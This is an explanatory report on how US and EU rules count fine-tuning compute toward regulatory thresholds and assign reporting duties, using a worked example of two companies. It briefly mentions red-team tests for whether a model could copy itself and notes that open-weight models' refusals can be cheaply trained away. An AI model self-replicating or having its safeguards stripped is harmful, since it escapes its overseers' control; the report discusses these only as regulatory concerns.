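# Fine-tuning of released AI models: how regulation counts the added compute and who must report it

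## Training compute, fine-tuning and the question of who reports

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, including notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The amount of compute at which these duties begin is called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and most American laws and orders set it at 10^26 FLOP.

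A compute threshold is easy to apply when one company does all the training. It is harder to apply when a company releases a trained model and someone else trains it further, because each has done part of the computing and may not know how much the other did. Laws differ on whether to add the two amounts of compute together and on which party must report to the regulator.

### From pre-training to distillation

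A language model consists of a fixed set of calculations and the numbers they use, called parameters or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model or continue training it. Some developers keep this file private, while others publish it. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and their developers have no reliable way to prevent or detect further training.

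Pre-training is the first training run and usually the largest. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Continued pre-training repeats this process on new data, starting from an existing model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company trained one of its earlier models on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it would handle long documents more efficiently. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the ancestor of that model, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the extra run used a little over 6 percent as many.

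Fine-tuning in the narrow sense means training on a much smaller and carefully chosen set of examples, such as model answers to medical questions. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note that pre-training and fine-tuning rest on the same technical operations and differ only in amount, data and effect, so there is no natural line between them that legislators could use. Many people use "fine-tuning" for any further training of an existing model, including continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, and this wider sense is the useful one for thresholds. Some variants reduce computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. They save less than one might expect because, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) notes, the frozen weights still take part in the calculation.

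In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires generating a lot of text, often several attempts at each problem. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Training the student can take little compute because the teacher has already been trained.

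### Estimating the compute

The standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from two steps. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much, because the program has to carry the error back through the layers and also find the change for each weight. That is another 4.

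Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, and for these N should be the number of active parameters. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The idle experts occupy memory but perform no arithmetic for that token, so the compute depends on active parameters, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compares the short formula, using active parameters for N, with a detailed count of the operations. The two results agree closely however few experts are active, and the gap shrinks as models grow.

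For example, Arcee trained its open-weight model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same value that *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

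When token counts are missing, a second method estimates compute by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by their peak speed and by the fraction of that speed they achieved. *How far can reasoning models scale*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, does this for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The reinforcement learning took 140,000 chip-hours on chips capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Assuming the chips achieved 30 percent of that speed, the run used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and this estimate changes in proportion to the assumed percentage.

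Reinforcement learning adds a term to the formula, because the model generates tokens and then trains on them. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, generated roughly 2 trillion tokens in this stage. The model has 37 billion active parameters. On the simplest assumption, that each token was used once for training, training took 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and generation brings the total to 5.9 × 10^23. Excluding generation would therefore lower the total by a quarter.

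### The growing share after pre-training

For a long time, it made little difference whether a rule counted training done after pre-training, because there was so little of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, excluding a small robotics model. With reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, later training has become large enough to matter for some developers, but far from all.

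Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the chip-hours used in each stage of training Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family had two variants built on a shared base: "Think", which reasons at length, and "Instruct", which simply follows instructions. At the high end, Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had spent more compute on training after pre-training than had gone into pre-training the base model.

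| Model | Later training, relative to pre-training | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | estimated FLOP, reinforcement learning only | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.6% | chip-hours, relative to the shared base | Morrison and colleagues |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | estimated FLOP, reinforcement learning only | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 9% | chip-hours, relative to the shared base | Morrison and colleagues |
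| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | developer's statement of its budget | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | estimated FLOP, reinforcement learning only | Epoch AI |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | developer's claim, without a FLOP figure | Cursor |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The Olmo base figure already includes some fine-tuning common to both variants, which makes the share added later look smaller. Chip-hours also overstate the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, because the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for generated text. Before reinforcement learning, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both trained on reasoning examples written by other reasoning models, so part of their ability came from compute that their tiny figures do not include.

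The amount of compute used for fine-tuning now varies enormously, which affects Heim and Koessler's argument for counting only pre-training compute. They gave three reasons: fine-tuning used little compute, the known relationships between compute and performance concerned pre-training, and repeating the measurement for each of the many versions that later developers make would be a great burden. The first reason no longer holds for models like Composer 1.5. The second is slightly weaker because OpenAI has published curves in which performance also rises steadily with reinforcement learning, though Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study of the matter. The burden of repeated measurement remains, and it is heaviest when the developer fine-tuning a model did not pre-train it.

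### Why compute, and how well it works

Legislators could have chosen another trigger, such as the number of users or scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter, largely for practical reasons. A developer can easily estimate it before a run begins from the planned size of the model and the planned amount of data, whereas tests require a trained model and user numbers are known only after release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check how much computing took place without seeing the code or the data. Larger runs also cost more. At the prices they assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold excludes most small firms and universities.

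Counting compute matters only because compute is roughly related to danger. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how more pre-training compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to go with better performance at practical tasks, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it. Each of these relationships is approximate. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, and the amount of harm depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and base most decisions about safeguards on the results of that scrutiny.

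The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that the ability developers get from a given amount of compute keeps changing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares a new base model, with at most 16 billion active parameters, to the company's own V4-Pro, with 49 billion, and finds that they perform about equally in its internal tests. The new model uses a third or less of the arithmetic per token, though the difference in total compute may be smaller because that also depends on the number of tokens. The paper credits better training data for part of the gain. A threshold fixed in FLOP will therefore miss more capable models each year unless someone lowers it.

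Pre-training compute is a crude guide to how capable or dangerous a model is, and the compute a later developer adds is a poorer one. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Pistillo and Villalobos add that developers can also use distillation to gain capability without the compute it would ordinarily require. Added compute can also overstate the danger, since a company might use a lot of it to turn a general model into a customer-service agent without making the model any more dangerous.

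### What a rule has to settle

Anyone who drafts a compute threshold for models that change hands has three things to decide:

1. Which activities count as training?
2. Whose compute goes into the total?
3. Who has to report?

Which activities a rule counts can matter more than where it sets the threshold. Any rule counts pre-training, but it may or may not count fine-tuning, the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning, the synthetic data that other models write for it, and the experiments and failed runs that precede the final one. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 82 percent of 8.34 million chip-hours. Including them makes the total more than five times as large as counting only the final runs. The 8.34 million excludes another 4.9 million hours, on different chips, used for synthetic data.

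A law could count each company's training compute separately. It could instead use a cumulative count, which adds the original training and all later training together, or a relative test, which measures the later training as a fraction of the original. A cumulative count can place a model above a threshold after a trivial amount of fine-tuning if the original was just below it. A relative test avoids that, but it can treat a very large addition to a very large model as minor.

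The reporting duty can fall on the original developer, on the downstream modifier (the party that trains the model further) or on both. How a rule counts compute does not determine who must report. A rule may add the original developer's compute to the total and still require only the modifier to report. The modifier can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but not the number of training tokens, which it also needs to use the formula. Unless the original developer has published a figure, the modifier has to guess. The original developer may likewise be unable to report the modifier's compute, since it may never learn that the modifier exists.

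### Company A and company B

Suppose that company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Company B, which has no other connection with A, downloads them and trains the model further with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. B's addition is 30 percent of the original compute, and the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. For American thresholds, the example uses figures ten times as large. A uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and B uses 2.4 × 10^25, which makes the total 1.04 × 10^26 and leaves B's addition at 30 percent.

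If the model has 50 billion active parameters, the formula implies that A trained it on about 27 trillion tokens and that B could have added 8 trillion through continued pre-training. At the 2024 prices above, the computing for the smaller version of the example would have cost A about $5.6 million and B about $1.7 million, so B need not be a very large company.

Neither company has performed 10^25 operations by itself, and their combined total exceeds that number by only 4 percent, so small decisions about what to count can determine whether the total is above or below it. If all of B's training were reinforcement learning and a rule left out the operations used to generate text, B's figure would fall by about a quarter, to 1.8 × 10^24, and the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^24.

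## The United States reporting order of 2023 and the export rule of 2025

The United States government first tied AI reporting to training compute in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at a seriously dangerous task, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defense.

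A company had to describe its current and planned training, state who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the company had to include the results of any it had already run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software tools to influence events, and whether the model could copy itself.

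The order required the Secretary to decide which models were large enough to report and set a provisional threshold until then. This threshold covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 39 days at a more realistic 30 percent of full speed.

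### Whose training the order counted

Section 4.2 does not mention fine-tuning, and it is unclear how to count compute when several companies train the same model. The threshold applies to the model rather than to a company or training run, so it arguably covers all the compute used to produce the weights, whoever did the training. But the reporting duty falls on companies and concerns their own activities, which suggests that each should count only the compute it used itself.

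In the larger version of the example, company A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was below the threshold, so it had nothing to report. If A's compute counts toward B's model, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and B has to report as the company developing the model. If each company counts only its own training, neither has to report. The order did not require A to tell B how much compute it had used, which B would need to know to calculate the total.

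A cumulative count would also cover trivial fine-tuning. If A had released a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, any company that fine-tuned it for an afternoon would have to report to the government on its security and its red-team tests. The drafters probably did not want this. One proposal to fix the order would count fine-tuning only above a 15 percent threshold.

Under the order, a model counted as dangerous if someone could easily modify it to do dangerous things, even if safety features kept ordinary users from using those abilities. A developer of open weights therefore had reason to think about what others might do with its model, even though the order did not explain how to count the compute they used to modify it.

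### The reporting rule proposed in September 2024

The Commerce Department began on January 26, 2024, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal would have settled most of the uncertainty about fine-tuning by changing what the threshold measured.

The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, as an example. Further training of an existing model therefore counted as training. But the reporting duty applied to a person "conducting any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, whereas the order's threshold had referred to a model. Nothing in the proposal added the compute of earlier runs by somebody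 else.

Under this text, neither A nor B has to report. B's run counts as training, but it used 2.4 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold, and A's run does not count toward B's total because B did not conduct it. B would have to report only if its own further training exceeded 10^26 operations. This helps B, which can tell from its own records whether it must report. But the government receives no report of a model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations, because two companies shared the work.

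The outcome is less clear if one company did both parts, because the proposal did not explain where one run ends and another begins. A company that pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used 2.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could call this one process of learning from data, or two. The broad definition of training favors one, since it refers to "any process" and covers both stages, but a company that preferred not to report could have argued for two.

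The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. They would have had to email the department by the 15th of April, July, October and January if they had conducted a run above the threshold or planned one within six months after the due date. The department would then have sent questions on the same subjects as the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If a company had no further large runs or clusters after a quarter in which it reported, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop filing.

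The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. These estimates fit a rule for the largest developers, but would have made little sense if everyone who fine-tuned a large open-weight model had to file.

B might still have had to report its hardware. The proposal kept the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. B did not need a cluster that large, though, because its training would take about three months on one a tenth the size, running at 30 percent of its maximum speed.

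### Cloud companies as reporters

The order's reporting duty and the September proposal gave the government limited information about foreign developers. Section 4.2 addressed these developers separately, with an instruction that American companies renting out computing power should report when a foreign customer uses it to train a large model. The Department of Commerce (2024) published a proposal for this requirement on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29.

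A report was due when a transaction by or for a foreign person "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A change in an existing arrangement could also trigger one. According to another summary, on JD Supra, the cloud company had to report only if it knew about the training, and its report had to include at least the customer's identity and information about the training run. The order also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. They would have to pass the same information to the American company, which had to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

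This arrangement does not depend on the developer's cooperation, but the compute provider does not know the model's history. If B is a foreign company that rents its chips in the United States, the provider can see roughly 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It cannot tell from its meters whether B started from random weights or from weights that A had already trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

The order's provisional definition for cloud reports covered a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations and trains on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. B's model arguably requires 1.04 × 10^26 operations in total, but the cloud provider would have to report only if B used a large enough cluster and the provider knew where the weights came from. If B split the work between two cloud companies, each would see only part of B's own training. If B were American, the proposal would not apply to it.

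### The export rule and published weights

A year later, an export rule gave the most detailed federal treatment of modified models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 15, 2025. The rule required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models out of the United States. It added an entry, 4E091, to the bureau's control list for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies based in 18 allied places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive these weights under an exception. For companies based elsewhere, the bureau would normally refuse a license.

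Like a company reporting under the 2023 order, an exporter had to count training compute, but the 2025 rule explained how. The total included pre-training and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", but not collecting and selecting data. A technical note derived the same factor of 6 per parameter and training example as the standard formula. The note did not limit the count to one company's training, so the total for B's model was 1.04 × 10^26 operations and the model fell within the entry's basic description.

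Whether B needed a license then depended on how the rule treated open weights. The rule did not control published weights, in keeping with the bureau's usual practice for published technology. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups used them to study safety, and small firms had built translation tools on them.

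The bureau recognized that people who use open weights often need to train them further, so it gave them an allowance. A model derived from published weights stayed free of the control unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

allowance = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × P).

P is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. It is not the compute of the model that B started from. Any model trained with fewer than P operations was exempt as well, because a hostile government had no reason to steal a closed model when it could download a better one. Both limits would rise as open-weight models improved.

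A summary in the National Law Review describes the 25 percent as a share of the operations actually used to train the most advanced open-weight model. This is simpler than the rule and can give a different limit. If the developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train that model but could have matched it with 1.2 × 10^26, the limit on further training would be 5 × 10^25 operations under the summary's version but only 3 × 10^25 under the rule.

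In the example, A's weights were below 10^26 and published, so A needed no license. B added 2.4 × 10^25, which is 30 percent of A's compute, but that percentage did not matter under the rule. As long as P was no higher than 10^26, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25, and B was under it by 4 percent. But the preamble to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25. If that number applied, B would be over the limit unless P were high enough to exempt it. The text of the regulation is the binding part, so B would be exempt, but a company in B's position would have wanted the bureau to confirm this before sending its weights abroad.

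The fixed allowance solved a practical problem that the order had left open, because B did not need to know how many tokens A had used. B could compare its own training with a published number, or with P once the bureau had issued guidance on it. The allowance was also generous. The preamble refers to "a relatively small amount" of additional training, but 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $17.5 million at the 2024 prices quoted earlier. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 used about a fortieth of that compute, by the estimate given earlier.

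Publishing a model also reset the count of added operations. Suppose B published its version and a company C trained it with another 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Only C's training would count as an addition, and it would be below the allowance, although the total including A's pre-training would be 1.28 × 10^26. If B instead sold the weights privately to C, the last published version would be A's, the additions would total 4.8 × 10^25, and C would be over the limit unless P was high enough.

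The rule also counted some of the compute behind distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to count the operations that produced the data. If that other model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter also had to add the compute used to train it, though never the same operation twice. If several such models had generated the data, only the one with the most training compute counted. For example, if B had trained A's model on the outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the total would have risen above 3 × 10^26. The allowance used the same definition of operations, so the closed model's compute would apparently have counted against it and put B far over the limit.

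The same provision seems to cover reinforcement learning, because the rule treated different versions of a model in training as a single data-generating model. If all of B's training were reinforcement learning, about 17 percent of the total operations would be training on B's own generated text. The operations that generated that text would count, so the total would stay at 1.04 × 10^26 rather than fall to 9.8 × 10^25.

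Moving the work abroad might not have helped B, because the rule also applied to foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law. Fine-tuning those models later on other chips did not exempt them. The bureau also told cloud companies to ask questions when they trained a model above the limit for a customer whose parent company was outside the allied places. But a company needed no new license if it published its weights, or if it kept them in the United States and sold access over the internet.

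### The federal position after the withdrawals

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The September proposal had not become a final rule, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The Commerce Department's power to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act and an earlier executive order, so the rescission removed the instruction to collect these reports but not the general power to ask for them. In May 2025, the department announced that it was withdrawing the export rule, just before exporters had to start complying.

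Federal policy has since moved toward voluntary review based on what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. The order did not define the term but told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities by August 1 and use the results to decide which models qualify. Under this approach, how A and B divided the training would not matter. B's version could qualify because B had made it much better at attacking computer systems, even if A's original did not qualify and B had used very little compute.

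B could also decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The government has used compulsion at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. That decision concerned a particular model and did not create a general duty to report.

Congress had not created such a duty by July 2026 either. The briefing presents mandatory federal testing before release as an option for Congress. It mentions two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The briefing's short descriptions of them include no compute threshold or rule for modified models. Several states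 have written compute thresholds into law.

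## American state laws, from California's vetoed bill to the statutes now in force

California's legislature passed a bill with a detailed rule for fine-tuned models before any state had a compute threshold in force. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test their models and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law also by Wiener, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its wording.

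### How SB 1047 treated fine-tuning

SB 1047 called a model above its threshold a "covered model", and even early versions of the bill made developers consider what other people might do with one. According to a California Senate bill analysis, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning. The April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), exempted developers from some duties if they could reasonably rule out such capabilities. The exemption applied only to covered models that were not derivatives of another model, so the original developer had to anticipate what fine-tuning might add.

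By July the bill had a numerical limit. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists what then counted as a "covered model derivative", including a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a covered model with that much compute or more created a new covered model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In August the legislature added a cost condition. The resulting text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, recognized two kinds of covered model until 2027:

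- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

Developers had to calculate both costs from the average price of cloud computing when the training began. At the 2024 prices quoted earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so a modifier who reached that number would already have spent more than $10 million. The cost condition would have protected modifiers only once prices had fallen by more than half. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that changing the condition would have taken another law.

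Like the fixed allowance in the export rule, this limit let a modifier rely on its own records. But its relative size varies, since 3 × 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the compute used to train a model at the threshold and 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much. The European Union instead set its limit as a fraction of the original model's compute.

### Who answered for a derivative

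A modifier who stayed below the limit had no duties under the bill, and the original developer remained responsible. Under the later text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer could not make a covered model or its derivatives available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Foley & Lardner. A modifier who passed the limit became the developer of a new covered model, which needed its own safety plan and tests. The modified model was no longer a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives did not cover it.

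This suited small modifiers but worried companies that publish weights. Meta, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others objected that an original developer cannot foresee or control every use of a model after its release. The problem is worse for open weights because a modifier can train away a model's refusals with far fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would then have been the only party with duties under the bill, although someone else had removed the safeguards.

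Supporters replied that the bill did not forbid open release. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by campaigners for the bill, says developers could publish a covered model's weights after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. This does not fully answer the objection, because the tests would have had to consider fine-tuning by strangers, and a model that is safe behind a company's own interface might fail them. There is still good reason to place the duty on the original developer, because it decides whether to publish the weights, cannot take them back, and is usually better able to run expensive tests than someone who fine-tunes the model for a few thousand dollars.

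Several amendments reduced the burden on developers. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to recall weights that others had downloaded. The standard of conduct became reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law. The definition of critical harm was limited to harm that the developer's actions, including the release, had caused or materially enabled. A court would probably have asked whether the wrongdoer could have done the same damage without the model. But the original developer was still responsible for derivatives whose fine-tuning fell below the limit.

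The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected mainly to using a model's size as the trigger. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. That criticism applies to any rule based on compute, however it treats fine-tuning.

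### The gap below 10^26

The fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already covered. The Assembly's analysis had defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of any "trained model". JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* quotes a later text that narrowed this to a trained covered model or a covered model derivative. Further training of a smaller model therefore did not count as fine-tuning under the bill, however much compute it used.

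The better reading is that the first kind of covered model covered a developer's own training from scratch and the second covered fine-tuning. Counting everyone's training toward the 10^26 operations a model was "trained using" might close the gap, but any fine-tuned version of a covered model would then exceed 10^26 automatically. The separate limit of 3 × 10^25 would have no purpose, and fine-tuned copies could hardly be mere derivatives.

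As a result, one model could be covered while another with the same total compute was not. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $105 million at the 2024 prices, and adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, and the company becomes the developer of a covered model. Another company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds another 9 × 10^25. The total is again 1.8 × 10^26, but neither this company nor the original developer has a covered model, even though this company did three times as much further training as the first.

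In the larger version of the running example, company A trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few for A to have had duties under SB 1047. Company B added 2.4 × 10^25. The fine-tuning rule would not have applied to B for two reasons: A's model was not covered, and B's addition was below 3 × 10^25. B's model would probably not have been covered even if both companies' compute were counted together. The total of 1.04 × 10^26 exceeded the compute threshold, but at 2024 prices it cost about $73 million, well below the required $100 million. Cloud prices would have had to be about 37 percent higher for the cost to reach that amount.

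If A had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, B's version would have been a covered model derivative. B would have spent about $17 million, exceeding the rule's $10 million threshold, but would have used fewer operations than the rule required. B would therefore have had no duties, and A would have had to take reasonable care about a version it might never have seen. Another 6 × 10^24 operations, costing about $4 million, would have brought B to the compute threshold and made it the developer of a covered model.

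### SB 53 and the compute a person has used

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Wiener, quoted in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that it does not make companies responsible for what others later do with their models. SB 53 has no category of derivatives and no minimum training cost. It has a general rule for counting compute rather than a separate limit for fine-tuning.

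The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the two definitions that contain the rule. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general model that used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that definition.

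This settles the case of a single company that trains in stages. If A itself pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used 2.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it would be a frontier developer. The federal proposal of September 2024 had left open whether these were one run or two. Two companies also can't avoid frontier developer status by deliberately dividing the work. California defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so the group's compute would count as one person's. Illinois has since adopted the same definition.

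The case is harder when A and B have no connection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as covering cumulative compute from initial training and later modification. This fairly describes how to measure a model, but it leaves open whether B must add A's compute to its own.

B's model is probably a frontier model. The rule counts the original training run, and it refers to a "preceding" model without saying that the same company must have made it. On this reading, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations. But B is probably not a frontier developer, because it has used only 2.4 × 10^25 operations. It has benefited from A's computing power, but in ordinary English it has not used that power to train a model. If the definition were meant to cover everyone who "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", the extra words about what the person has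 used would add almost nothing.

On the other hand, the person's compute must meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the original run. One could argue that B adopts A's run by building on it. This reading would also serve the law's purpose better in one respect, because the public would otherwise receive no transparency report for a model above the threshold.

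But the broader reading would cover far too many people, because it could include even trivial fine-tuning of a model already above the threshold, as a cumulative reading of the 2023 order would have done. The law's phrase "or other material modifications", which follows fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, suggests that trivial fine-tuning should not count, but the law sets no numerical threshold for what is material. The narrower reading seems better because it avoids this problem by counting only the compute each person has used, although it leaves the same kind of gap as SB 1047.

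The wording protects A more clearly. B's training does not count toward A's total, because A did not apply it. If A releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, A does not later become a frontier developer because of training that others add, however much they add.

If a court did adopt the cumulative reading, B would have trouble applying it. SB 53 does not require A to tell B how much compute it used, yet if A had used 7.5 × 10^25 operations rather than 8 × 10^25, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 and B would have no duties. B would also have to decide whether "computing for" reinforcement learning includes generating text. The phrase seems broad enough to include it, and the answer could also determine whether the total is above the threshold.

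### What the revenue test does to small modifiers

SB 53 classifies a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators first added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small startups, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. According to a later Assembly analysis, they raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

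Suppose B has $80 million in revenue and a court counts A's compute. B would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed the model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, which an ordinary model card can contain. B would also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the law's whistleblower protections. B would not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so B would not face them even if it failed to publish the transparency report.

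With $600 million of revenue, B would have all the duties. It would need a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It would also have to summarize those assessments in its transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. Whose compute to add therefore matters far more to a large modifier than to a small one.

Revenue is an odd way to decide who should have these duties. A bank with $1 billion of revenue would count as large if it became a frontier developer through fine-tuning, even if little of its business involved AI, while a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no sales would not. A small modifier would also count as large if a large company controlled it. But revenue is easy to check, and a large company can usually afford the paperwork.

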